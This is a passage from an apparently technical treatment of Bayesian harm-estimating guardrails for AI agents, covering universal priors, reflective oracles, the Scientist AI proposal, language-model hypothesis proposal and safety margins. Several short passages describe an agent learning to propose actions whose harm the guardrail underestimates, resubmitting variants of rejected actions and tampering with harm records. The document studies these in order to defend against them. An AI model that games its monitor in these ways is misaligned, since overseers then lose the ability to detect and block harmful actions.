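Suppose a 1,000-bit program determines every observation. The mixture then gives the whole record a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. Each time the mixture gives the actual next observation a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record so far at least halves. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an endless record.

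*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that Bayesian bounds of this kind hold for any computable environment with Solomonoff's class. Hutter adds that no other simply computable prior improves on the bound by more than a constant, and that for most environments a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

The universal prior also gives weight to special parameter values. If an ornithologist spreads a prior smoothly over the proportion of ravens that are black, the hypothesis "all ravens are black" has a prior probability of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise that probability. Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to a proportion of exactly one, and to every other computable proportion. The same applies to the pump's failure rate, which could be any number between 0 and 1.

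The universal prior also helps when a theory is proposed after the data it explains. Astronomers knew about Mercury's irregular orbit long before Einstein explained it, so it is unclear what prior his theory should have had. The universal prior depends only on a theory's length, so a theory that fits the data by storing them gets a lower prior for the extra length. Engineers who think of the faulty relay only after seeing the voltage dips would not have to choose its prior with the dips in mind.

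Hutter shows that the predictor's log loss exceeds that of any computable Bayesian mixture by at most the length of the program for that mixture, even when no program can compute the world that produces the data. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), conclude that one can use the prior without assuming that the world is computable. They warn, however, that only the predictions keep their guarantee when the truth is outside the prior's hypothesis class. The posterior may oscillate forever, and estimates of hidden variables and causes may be wrong. A harm estimator depends on those estimates when it evaluates an action that nobody has tried.

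The bound has two weaknesses for harm estimation even when the truth is in the class. It limits only the total loss, so the predictor could incur all 1,000 bits at once by giving a single explosion a probability of $2^{-1000}$. It also covers only observations that someone makes. In the reactor case, "stable at every temperature" and "stable up to the old limit, then runs away" agree on every past run. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, the prior's preference for short programs sets its odds at about one to a million. The past runs don't change those odds, so the harm estimate for the higher temperature stays at about 0.01.

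### No computer can calculate it

$M(x)$ can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of length $\ell$ prints $x$. The total rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print the reactor's records. $M$ is therefore enumerable but not finitely computable, in the terminology of *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003). A predicted probability is a ratio of two such totals, so a harm estimate could rise or fall as the computation continues.

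Any computable substitute for Solomonoff's mixture will fail to predict some world that the mixture would learn to predict. For any computable predictor of yes-or-no events, there is a world that always produces the outcome to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program can compute this world by running the predictor, so the world is in Solomonoff's class. The ideal mixture would learn to predict it after a limited number of errors, while the computable predictor would never give the outcome that occurs a probability above one half.

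Hutter replies that the universal prior is a "gold standard" for practitioners to approximate. He lists several approximations, including file compressors, the minimum description length principle and the speed prior, which favours programs that run quickly. They have worked on many problems, but each misses some patterns. For example, a standard compressor looks for repeated strings, so it cannot detect that a short program generates the digits of π.

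Demski and Garrabrant also defend studying predictors that nobody can run, since the aim is to understand something that matters for practical systems too. They object to this particular idealization because it requires a reasoner much larger than the world it reasons about. Real systems are smaller than the world and part of it.

### The predictor inside the world it predicts

A predictor could plausibly face an adversarial environment. For example, an agent that can see a guardrail's estimates might learn to propose actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. The true hypothesis about such an environment must also describe the predictor, so a predictor that modelled the environment in full detail would need a model of itself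 as large as itself.

Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that applies Bayes' rule to Levin's class cannot be computed in the way the class requires. Any universe that contains such an agent is therefore outside the class and has a prior of zero. Suppose two neighbouring power grids each have an ideal universal guardrail, and the load on each grid depends on which lines the other guardrail lets its agent switch off. The true hypothesis about either grid includes the other guardrail, so neither guardrail has the true hypothesis in its model class.

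Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each Bayesian player in an endlessly repeated game gives the others' actual strategies positive prior weight, the players learn to play almost a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors are over that class.

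Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They describe a small class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response is also in this class, but it no longer is if one adds "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move.

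Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given randomized program prints 1 with a probability above $p$. The program may also query the oracle, which can create a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0 and then print the other digit, so any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering this query at random. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

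Leike and colleagues prove that the class of all environments computable with such an oracle contains its own Bayesian mixture. Agents that use this class can therefore give positive weight to worlds containing other agents like themselves, as the two grids require. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor (2025), report that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supply one.

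No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approaches one in the limit by repeatedly revising its answers, but nobody can tell when an answer is close enough. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power and must know every consequence of their beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose oracle answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions. When a program gets stuck, a reflective oracle may assign the lost probability to either outcome arbitrarily, but the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's prior does. The drawbacks are that all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the inductor exists and that its predictions converge on the truth in every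 universe in its class. They consider it an open problem to train neural networks that robustly approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity.

These constructions answer the objection that a universal class must exclude the predictor's own world. They do so by assuming even more computing power than Solomonoff did, so they give little direct help to someone building a guardrail.

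### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching from one universal machine to another changes every $K$ by at most the length of a translation program, and Hutter expects this length to be reasonable for natural machines. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. It also describes a 2011 proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the set of Solomonoff priors for all universal machines is the same as the set of universal mixtures, so choosing a machine is another way of choosing a prior.

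A translation program of 100 bits can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Each reactor run provided about 0.09 units of log-evidence for the contaminant, so offsetting such a change would take about 770 runs. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for every run, no number of runs would offset it.

Hutter concedes that predictions from short records can be arbitrary. He proposes first giving the predictor all available scientific knowledge, which shortens descriptions and makes the choice of machine matter less. He illustrates this with a sequence that repeats a single image of about a million bits. The original bound allows about a million errors, but after the predictor has seen the image once, a sharper bound allows only a small constant number.

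Background knowledge could help the reactor's guardrail in the same way. If the predictor is given a handbook that describes runaway reactions, the clause about a runaway above the old limit might need only 3 extra bits instead of 20. The odds of the runaway hypothesis would then be one to eight, and the harm estimate would rise from 0.01 to 0.11, above the threshold of 0.05. This depends on the handbook covering the right kind of accident.

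Bad prior weights can also keep an agent from gathering the data that would correct them. Leike and colleagues describe *dogmatic priors*, under which an agent is almost certain that any departure from a particular policy leads to permanent disaster, so it never departs from the policy and never finds out that it was wrong. In their example, two players of a coin-matching game both have the truth in their model class, but they stick to fixed sequences of moves even though one of them loses two thirds of the rounds and could easily do better. Similarly, a guardrail that wrongly rejects an action gets no data from that action's outcome.

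### The price of a tiny prior

The harm bound for dependent data requires $\alpha$, the cutoff for the credible set, to be smaller than the failure probability $\delta$ times the prior of the true hypothesis. If the truth is a 1,000-bit program and $\delta$ is 1%, this means

$$\alpha < 0.01 \times 2^{-1000} \approx 9 \times 10^{-304},$$

or about 10<sup>−303</sup>. A weight this small hardly affects an average, but it can determine the bound, which is a maximum over the credible set.

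Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the credible set is always finite. Their inequality implies that the set has at most about $1 + \ln(1/P_1)/\alpha$ members, where $P_1$ is the posterior weight of its leading hypothesis. If $P_1$ is one half, the set could contain about 7 × 10<sup>302</sup> hypotheses, far too many to search.

The set would certainly contain alarming programs. Suppose the reactor has completed a million safe runs. One program in Solomonoff's class predicts a million safe runs followed by an explosion. It is only slightly longer than a program that predicts safe runs forever, because all it has to specify in addition is the number of runs. Hutter shows that after $n$ identical observations, the universal predictor assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$ to the next one being different. For a million runs, $K(n)$ is at most about 29 bits plus a constant. Ignoring the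 constant, the probability of a different outcome is at least about two in a billion.

An averaging guardrail can allow a run with a risk that small, but the worst-case guardrail rejects it. Two in a billion is far more than 10<sup>−303</sup>, so the doomsday program is in the credible set and the harm bound for the next run is 1. If we ignore the constants, the same would happen on every run until roughly the 10<sup>297</sup>th.

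The argument applies to almost any action. We can add an exception to the best hypothesis, "but this action causes harm the next time someone takes it". If the exception takes 100 bits to write, the new hypothesis has about 10<sup>−30</sup> times the weight of the original and is still in the credible set. So even after the data have identified the true hypothesis, the guardrail would reject nearly every action, as it did in the bandit experiment when $\alpha$ was close to zero.

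Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem, and note that simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how large the dataset is. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Each demonstration would refute the exceptions that predicted harm on that occasion, but not those that predict harm on the next one.

A larger $\alpha$ makes the guardrail usable but limits the guarantee to short hypotheses. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, the true hypothesis needs a prior above 1 in 10,000, so its program can be at most 13 bits long, which is too short to describe much about a reactor.

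A small $\alpha$ does have one advantage. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm has occurred or that someone has recorded it. The two agree while the recording works, but if it fails, the data will favour the second, which is wrong. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability that the credible set contains both hypotheses until the first such failure approaches one. If tampering with the records is harm under the correct hypothesis, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper with them.

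### From a missing hypothesis to an unsampled one

A universal prior gives the reactor's contaminant hypothesis a positive probability if the hypothesis can be written as a program. If the hypothesis also allows the recorded data, the membership test gives it a positive score. But the sampler still has to find it, so a hypothesis that would have been missing from a narrower prior may now go unsampled instead.

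A computer that had tested 10<sup>18</sup> programs a second since the Big Bang would by now have covered only the programs of up to about 117 bits. Simulation-based calibration would not reveal that longer programs had been missed, because it needs about $3/w$ simulations to include a hypothesis of prior weight $w$, or 3 × 10<sup>301</sup> simulations for a 1,000-bit program.

Replacing a fixed model class with a universal one is still progress if something can suggest the right hypothesis. Suppose an engineer reads about a faulty relay in another grid's incident report. With a fixed class, someone would have to add a variable for relay settings and choose a prior for it. With a universal class, the engineer can write the hypothesis as a program and, if it runs in reasonable time, score it immediately on the existing logs. A better search can also reduce the remaining error.

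It is not progress if the sampler can never reach the hypothesis, however much computing power it gets. The sampler then determines the *effective prior*, the prior for which its draws would be exactly right. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so we can recover the effective prior by dividing the sampler's probabilities $Q(h \mid D)$ by the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{eff}}(h) \;\propto\; \frac{Q(h \mid D)}{P(D \mid h)}.$$

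The table applies this to the power-grid sampler that generates the faulty relay once in a million draws.

| Hypothesis | Stated prior | Relative likelihood | Share of draws | Effective prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 0.6 | 1 | 71.4% | 0.67 |
| Weak neighbour | 0.3 | 0.8 | 28.6% | 0.33 |
| Faulty relay | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0001% | 0.0000003 |

The designers gave the relay a prior probability of one in ten, but the guardrail behaves as if they had given it about one in four million. The other two effective priors are the same as if the model left out the relay.

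An engineer can recalculate the relay's effective prior after giving the sampler more training or better exploration. If it rises towards the stated prior of 0.1, the sampler had a search problem, and more computing power is a sensible remedy. If it stays near zero for every amount of compute and every set of logs, the sampler is in practice using a different prior from the stated one. Calibration around the observed data may not reveal this.

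Several design choices can permanently exclude a hypothesis. The sampler may lack a step needed to build it, or may have a maximum program length that is too short for it. A time limit on the scoring program removes hypotheses that take too long to simulate, and the training data may never lead the network near others. A team that claims to have a universal model class should therefore publish these limits along with the prior. It should also test the sampler on long or slow hypotheses written by other people.

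The 2026 version of the Scientist AI similarly depends on its search. Bengio and colleagues average over only a small set of explanatory statements from the Explainer. If the Explainer never proposes "there is a contaminant in the feedstock", the average omits that explanation, however large its weight under the exact posterior.

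## Hypotheses written in natural language and proposed by language models

Engineers describe faults in words, and most records of past accidents are text. A harm estimator whose hypotheses are sentences could use far more of this knowledge than one limited to a fixed set of variables, and a language model could suggest explanations that the designers never thought of. The most ambitious design of this kind is the 2026 version of the Scientist AI, by Bengio and colleagues.

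### A model class of sentences and programs

The design starts from statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Each must describe something definite about the world. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualify, but "Hello!" does not. Every valid statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

For each of these statements, a causal model gives the other statements that directly affect it and a rule that computes its truth value from theirs and some random noise. On the power grid, "the neighbouring line disconnects" might depend on "the relay has the wrong setting" and "the load is above 800 amperes". Nobody can list the rules for infinitely many statements, so each causal model is a computer program that takes a statement and returns its rule. These programs are the hypotheses, and all of them have a prior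 above zero. Shorter programs are meant to get more weight, much as they do under Solomonoff's prior.

A causal model $W$ is *correct* if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution:

$$P_0(\,\cdot \mid W) = P^*(\,\cdot\,).$$

Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists. Since every model has positive prior weight, this amounts to realizability and makes the problem M-closed by assumption. In Remark 3.12, Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing to the generality of the language. Programs can be any length, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. They conclude that the language could express every known scientific model.

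This is a good answer to the omission in the reactor example, where the designers had no variable for feedstock composition, but it is a weaker defence of the requirement itself. The true distribution may differ from every known scientific model, and the Church–Turing thesis is about calculations, so it does not settle whether the world follows a computable law. A correct model must also be right about everything, including which facts people record and how the system's predictions affect the world. A guardrail could work with a model that only gives the right harm probabilities for the actions that agents actually propose.

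### Expressed, weighted, understood and proposed

Even if Requirement 3.11 holds, the faulty relay may not affect the guardrail's estimate. The table separates four questions that people tend to merge when they defend natural language in general terms.

| Question | How the relay hypothesis could fail | Kind of error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system express it? | The system accepts only formulas, and none has a term for relays | Model error | Write the hypothesis in the system's own format |
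| Does it have usable prior weight? | Its prior is so small that the logs cannot raise it in time | Model error | Multiply its prior by its likelihood |
| Do the words mean what the engineers intend? | The predictor takes "wrong setting" to mean "different from the maintenance file" | Usually inference error | Ask in several wordings and about the opposite |
| Does the system ever propose it? | It proposes only statements about line loads | Inference error | Search many sets of proposals for it |

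Remark 3.12 answers only the first question. Statements have an advantage over programs on the second. The prior of a statement is its average probability over all causal models, weighted by their priors. Even if each complete model has a prior of $2^{-1000}$, the statement "the relay has the wrong setting" could have a prior of 10%. This helps a guardrail that averages, but not the harm bound for dependent data, which depends on the prior of the complete true hypothesis.

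The data must supply the 10%, because a prior based on program length contains no information about how often technicians set relays wrongly. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which lets experience with old relays carry over to new ones. But this requirement cannot settle the reactor case, because "stable up to the old limit, then runs away" and "stable at every temperature" are both laws that hold at all times.

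### What the words mean

For the third question, Bengio and colleagues say a predictor has *semantic coverage* if it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement, unless the data logically justify doing so. Remaining ambiguity should show up as uncertainty. Suppose we ask whether switching off the line will cause "a blackout", and the predictor cannot tell whether this means a regional or a national one. If the probability is 18.9% for a regional blackout and 0.1% for a national one, giving each reading equal weight yields 9.5%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold still rejects the action. If the predictor had settled on the national reading, the guardrail would have accepted the action.

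A misreading of the relay statement does less damage if it is consistent. Any statement splits the possibilities into two groups, and the average over both is right if the predictor uses the same meaning throughout. But suppose the predictor takes "wrong setting" to mean "will disconnect the line under load" when it estimates the statement's probability, 30%, and "different from the maintenance file" when it estimates the harm, 3%. The average is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 3%, or 1.8%, and the guardrail accepts the action.

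Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the right meanings because the same words occur in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and reports of measurements. A wrong reading might fit some of these sentences but should not fit all of them. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. The assumption is probably least secure for dangers that have rarely or never occurred, since few sentences then constrain the meaning. Bengio and colleagues advise uncertainty or abstention where the constraint is weak.

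A misreading can also be a model error. If the record cannot distinguish between two readings, such as harm and recorded harm, even the exact posterior may favour the wrong one.

### When the Explainer leaves out the relay

The predictor $Q$ can answer a query directly, which resembles a quick intuitive judgement, or with help from the *Explainer*. This is a second trained model that proposes a small set of statements relevant to the query, sometimes with a suggestion of how they depend on one another. The Explainer supplies only the statements. $Q$ supplies their probabilities and the probability of harm if they are true or false. For a single statement $z$, the estimate for action $a$ is

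$$Q(z)\,Q(\text{harm} \mid a, z) + Q(\neg z)\,Q(\text{harm} \mid a, \neg z).$$

The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results.

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency. This fits the formula, because with exact probabilities the answer is the same whichever statements the Explainer proposes. Suppose it proposes only "the neighbouring line is close to its limit", which has a posterior of 20%. If the statement is false, either there is spare capacity or the relay is faulty, and the exact harm probability is (0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 60%) / 0.8, or 23.1%. Averaging over whether the statement is true or false still gives 18.9%, even though the Explainer did not propose the relay fault.

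$Q$ is not exact, though. Its answer to a question about a line with a comfortable load may not mention relays, and it may treat "not close to its limit" as meaning "spare capacity".

| Statements proposed | Harm probabilities from $Q$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak neighbour, with an exact $Q$ | 2% if true, 23.1% if false | 18.9% |
| Weak neighbour, with a $Q$ that overlooks the relay | 2% if true, 1% if false | 1.2% |
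| Weak neighbour and faulty relay, with the same $Q$ | 2% for the neighbour, 60% for the relay, 1% if neither | 18.9% |

An unproposed statement therefore distorts the estimate through $Q$'s remaining answers. If the Explainer includes the relay in only some of its sets, the estimate lies between 1.2% and 18.9%, and it passes the 5% threshold once the relay is in more than about 21% of them. An engineer should also look at the results from individual sets. If $Q$ were exact, all sets would give the same result, so a mixture of 1.2% and 18.9% is a clear sign that $Q$ is inexact.

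The omission also affects training. $Q$ learns about unobserved facts partly by estimating the statements the Explainer proposes and adjusting when they explain the data badly. It gets none of this training on statements the Explainer never proposes.

### Claims that someone has made

In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, most of the training data are *communication acts*, which record only that somebody said something. If a technician writes that a relay disconnects too early, the dataset contains the fact that the technician wrote this. Under Requirement 4.6, whenever a query involves such a record, the Explainer must include the claim itself, here "the relay disconnects too early", among the statements it proposes.

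The rule is meant to make $Q$ learn about the world as well as about what people say. A claim gets no credit merely because someone made it. $Q$ would also assign a probability to the Flat Earth Society's assertion that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and Bengio and colleagues expect that probability to be negligible.

For a guardrail, the rule makes it harder to ignore a warning someone has already given. It doesn't help with a danger nobody has described, such as a kind of bank fraud that first appears next year. It also applies only if the query involves the record, and a query about switching off a line might not involve the maintenance log. A report about a relay on another grid brings in the facts about that relay, but the Explainer must still propose the hypothesis "our relay has the same fault" itself. Engineers could partly fix this by turning every incident report in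 their archive into a statement about their own system and requiring the Explainer to consider it.

Bengio and colleagues concede that $Q$'s internal representations could also contain beliefs that no statement expresses. Some of these beliefs may concern a danger, and the Explainer would be unable to reveal them.

### Partial explanations

The Explainer's small sets of statements build on the 2025 Scientist AI proposal's idea that the system need not generate a complete theory of the world for every query. It can instead give a *partial explanation*, which includes only the parts that matter for the question and leaves the rest open.

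Partial explanations make the search easier. Suppose there are three wrong settings, at which the relay disconnects its line at 600, 800 or 1,000 amperes. Each has a posterior probability of 10%, and their harm probabilities are 95%, 80% and 5%. A sampler of complete hypotheses has to find all three. If it finds only the third, its estimate of the probability of harm is 1.75%. The partial explanation "the relay has the wrong setting" covers all three at once, with a posterior probability of 30% and an average harm probability of 60%.

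But $Q$ must now do that averaging internally. If it accounts for only the mildest setting, it gives the partial explanation a harm probability of 5%, and the estimate is 2.4%. The mode is then missed in the predictor instead of the sampler, which makes the omission harder to detect.

Partial explanations also complicate the membership test, because the sentence "the relay has the wrong setting" does not determine how often voltage dips should occur. To get a likelihood that does not depend on $Q$, an engineer has to fill in the details, for example by writing each of the three settings as a complete hypothesis and scoring it.

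### Language models that add hypotheses to a list

The Explainer is so far only a set of requirements, but researchers have tested a related idea in simulated laboratories. A language model proposes formulas, and ordinary numerical methods fit and weigh them, so each formula's score is independent of the model that proposed it.

In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) tested a program on 57 simulated chemical reactions. For each one, the program had to find the formula that gives the reaction rate from seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. Nine reactions followed standard laws, and the other 48 followed combinations of mechanisms. One version of the program could use only the nine standard laws. The other started with those nine plus up to twelve suggestions from GPT-5.6 Luna, and requested six more whenever its leading formula fitted badly. A run passed if its prediction error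 on new conditions was below a fixed limit.

After 15 observations, the version with suggestions had a pass rate 33 percentage points higher over all 57 reactions and 40 points higher over the 48 outside the original list. Its prediction error on those 48 was about 96% lower. Both versions always passed on the nine standard reactions, so the additional formulas did not lower the pass rate there. Murphy points out that the comparison measures the combined effect of the initial and later suggestions, so it cannot isolate how much the expansion in response to a bad fit contributed.

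The program also chose its own experiments, looking for conditions under which its candidate formulas gave different predictions. In a test on twelve of the reactions, this reduced the error by about two thirds compared with random experiments. A guardrail often can't choose experiments this way, because the most informative experiment may be the dangerous action.

A form of predictive check triggers expansion. The program computes the leading formula's relative error on each observation and takes the median, so that a few odd measurements don't set off a search. Murphy acknowledges that this can delay expansion after a single informative failure, which is a serious drawback for a harm estimator. In the reactor case, 3 of the 20 runs had pressure spikes, and the other 17 could keep the median low indefinitely. A guardrail should instead respond to the worst-fitting observations, although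 this would cause more false alarms. No trigger based on fit can detect a rival hypothesis that agrees with the leading one on every past run.

After 25 observations, about 37 of the 171 runs still failed. In one example, the true rate kept rising with the concentration of a substance, but after 15 observations the program preferred a formula in which the rate levels off. That formula must underestimate the rate at high enough concentrations, which would matter in an overheating reactor, for example.

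The weights can hide such failures because they sum to one over the formulas on the list. Murphy notes that they do not account for models that nobody has proposed. In another experiment, on blood sugar in a simulated diabetic patient, one model reached 99.81% of the weight after six trials, but that figure only compares it with the others on the list. The chemistry program also cuts its list to six formulas once one fits well and has over 90% of the weight. A harm estimator that did this might remove the only hypothesis that predicts an explosion.

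### Failing to propose and failing to select

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) add new hypotheses without waiting for a trigger. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes twelve formulas at the start and three more after every new observation. It is given the current weights and each formula's errors, but on three of the four benchmarks it gets no description of the task and no meaningful variable names. In one run, the correct formula was missing at first, entered the list at the ninth observation and immediately ranked first. It later lost first place for a while, then regained it. The language model can also bring back discarded formulas every fifth round, which is a sensible protection against deleting a hypothesis too early.

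On all four benchmarks, the method had a lower final prediction error than the systems Yuh and colleagues compared it with. On the two benchmarks where they tested the effect of feedback, the error was highest when the language model saw neither the weights nor the errors.

They also separated failures to propose the correct formula from failures to select it. In 217 runs with 20 random observations each, they added the correct formula to eleven alternatives from the language model. Selecting by Bayes' rule picked the correct formula 84.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% when the language model chose. Better proposals would not have helped in the 15% of runs where Bayes' rule failed, because the correct formula was already on the list. The likely causes are scarce data and unsuitable priors on the formulas' parameters. The result varied between benchmarks. On one based on physical laws,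 the language model chose correctly 90.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for Bayes' rule.

A team can repeat this test by simulating plants with faults it chooses. If the estimate is right when the team adds the true fault to the hypotheses but wrong when the language model has to propose it, the model's proposals need to be improved.

The program accepts only certain mathematical operations, and in 12 of the 84 main runs these could not express the true law. One such law was Malus's law, which uses a cosine to describe how polarized light passes through a filter. The language model presumably knows this law from optics textbooks, but the format for that benchmark had no sine or cosine, so the law was strictly missing from the prior. A language model can write almost any hypothesis in natural language, but the system cannot use one that its format cannot express.

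When the data don't settle which hypothesis is right, the harm estimate can also depend on which hypotheses were proposed. Yuh and colleagues give each formula on the list the same prior weight. Under that rule, if a language model proposed both "stable at every temperature" and "runs away above the old limit" for the reactor, and the records supported them equally, each would get half the weight and the harm estimate would be about 0.46. If it proposed only the first, the estimate would be 0.01. The effective prior in such a system therefore depends largely on which hypotheses the language model tends to propose.

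### Do the probabilities fit together?

The accuracy of the Explainer's average depends on the probabilities that go into it. An exact posterior obeys the *law of total probability*, which means the direct answer to a question equals the average over any set of exclusive possibilities that covers every case. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models obey this law without special training.

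In one question, several sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. The model is asked, in separate conversations, for the probability that it closes, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

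Potash measured, in log-odds, the gap between a model's direct answer and the average built from its other answers. By asking some questions in three wordings, Potash could separate random variation from *persistent* incoherence, which remains across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part, with 95% interval | Average closer to the truth than the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 47% |
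| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 44% |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it weights large errors more heavily and comes from a subset of the questions. For the best two models, the average gap corresponds to less than 2 percentage points. A gap of 0.35 is roughly the difference between 5% and 7%, which is enough to change a guardrail's decision. Repeating the question and averaging the answers reduces the random part but not the persistent part. A fixed correction would not remove the persistent part either, because the direction of the errors mostly varies from question to question.

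The last column shows that, for every model, the average over explanations was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time, which is discouraging for a system that relies on such averages. These models were not trained to make the two agree. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to penalize such inconsistencies, so the result is a reason to test that training, not evidence that it fails. Longer reasoning did not help. DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, and when different wordings of one question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

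Incoherence is evidence of inference error, because the target posterior is always coherent. It is also a practical warning sign, because it can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had between two and five times the error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since two different answers to one question cannot both be right. Potash used only questions whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so the test did not cover the low probabilities at which a guardrail usually has to decide.

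The test also supplies the possibilities to average over, which the Explainer would have to find for itself. For example, the predictor that does not account for the faulty relay unless someone mentions it gives a direct harm estimate of about 1.2%. If an engineer supplies the relay statement, the average is 18.9%, a gap of almost 3 in log-odds and about eight times the largest gap in the table. If nobody supplies it, the average is also 1.2% and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when the prior excludes the relay and the predictor matches the resulting posterior exactly.

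## Setting safety margins and deciding when to abstain

A harm estimate still contains some error after testing and repair, so teams usually add a safety margin. With a threshold of 5%, for example, the guardrail might accept only actions with estimates below 4%. A team can base a margin for inference error on measurements of the sampler, but a margin for model error has to rest on an assumption from outside the model.

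### A margin for the predictor's error

Suppose that on a query drawn at random from those in deployment, the predictor $Q$ is within $\delta$ of the exact posterior $P_n$ with a probability above $1-\beta$. For a threshold $t$, the implication

$$Q(\text{harm}) < t - \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; P_n(\text{harm}) < t$$

then also holds with a probability above $1-\beta$. Bengio and colleagues make this argument in the 2026 paper for any interval of probabilities. If $\delta$ is 1 percentage point and the threshold is 5%, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 4%.

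Their own guardrail needs a more carefully set margin because it compares two estimates. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. Suppose $Q$ gives a 1.5% probability of harm with the answer and 1% without it, a rise of 0.4 in log-odds. If each estimate could be off by half a percentage point, the true probabilities might be 2% and 0.5%, a rise of 1.4.

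Engineers can estimate $\delta$ by running a slow reference method on a random sample of queries and recording the gaps. If none of 299 queries has a gap above $\delta$, they can be 95% confident that $\beta$ is below 1%.

But $\beta$ is an average over queries. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. A $\beta$ of 1% allows about 100 large errors, so the guardrail could accept all 50 dangerous actions without violating the bound. Resubmission adds to the risk, even if the agent doesn't understand the guardrail. If it submits 100 variants of a rejected action and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one variant has a large error. Engineers should therefore measure $\delta$ on the agent's actual proposals, separately for the most dangerous kinds, and limit resubmissions.

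Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, a separate estimator of the predictor's error, so that the threshold could adapt to each query. This would be better than a single fixed margin, although the error estimator could fail on the same queries as the predictor.

### A margin for unsampled weight

If a sampler misses hypotheses with a total posterior weight of $m$ but generates the rest in the right proportions, the worst case is that all the missed hypotheses predict certain harm. The posterior's harm probability $H_P$ is then limited by the sampler's estimate $H_Q$:

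$$H_P \;\le\; (1-m)\,H_Q + m.$$

In the original power-grid example, the sampler missed the faulty relay, which had a weight of 0.3, and estimated the harm at 1.3%. The bound is 30.9%, and the exact value is 18.9%. For the guardrail to accept an estimate of 1.3% at a threshold of 5%, the team would have to show that $m$ is below about 3.8%.

Eighty exact posterior draws would be enough to show this with 95% confidence, if the sampler could generate all of them with reasonable probability. But the team usually lacks exact draws for the real data. The simulation tests supply exact draws, but they measure the missed weight averaged over datasets. For data simulated from the prior, the average posterior weight of any hypothesis equals its prior weight. In the variant where the relay had a prior of 1 in 10,000, the average missed weight is therefore 0.01%, but on the operator's actual logs it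 was 52%. A margin based on the average would have left the estimate at 1.1%, when the exact figure was 31%.

Simulated datasets that resemble the real one, or reference runs on the real data, give a closer figure but still no strict upper limit.

### Why the posterior gives no margin for model error

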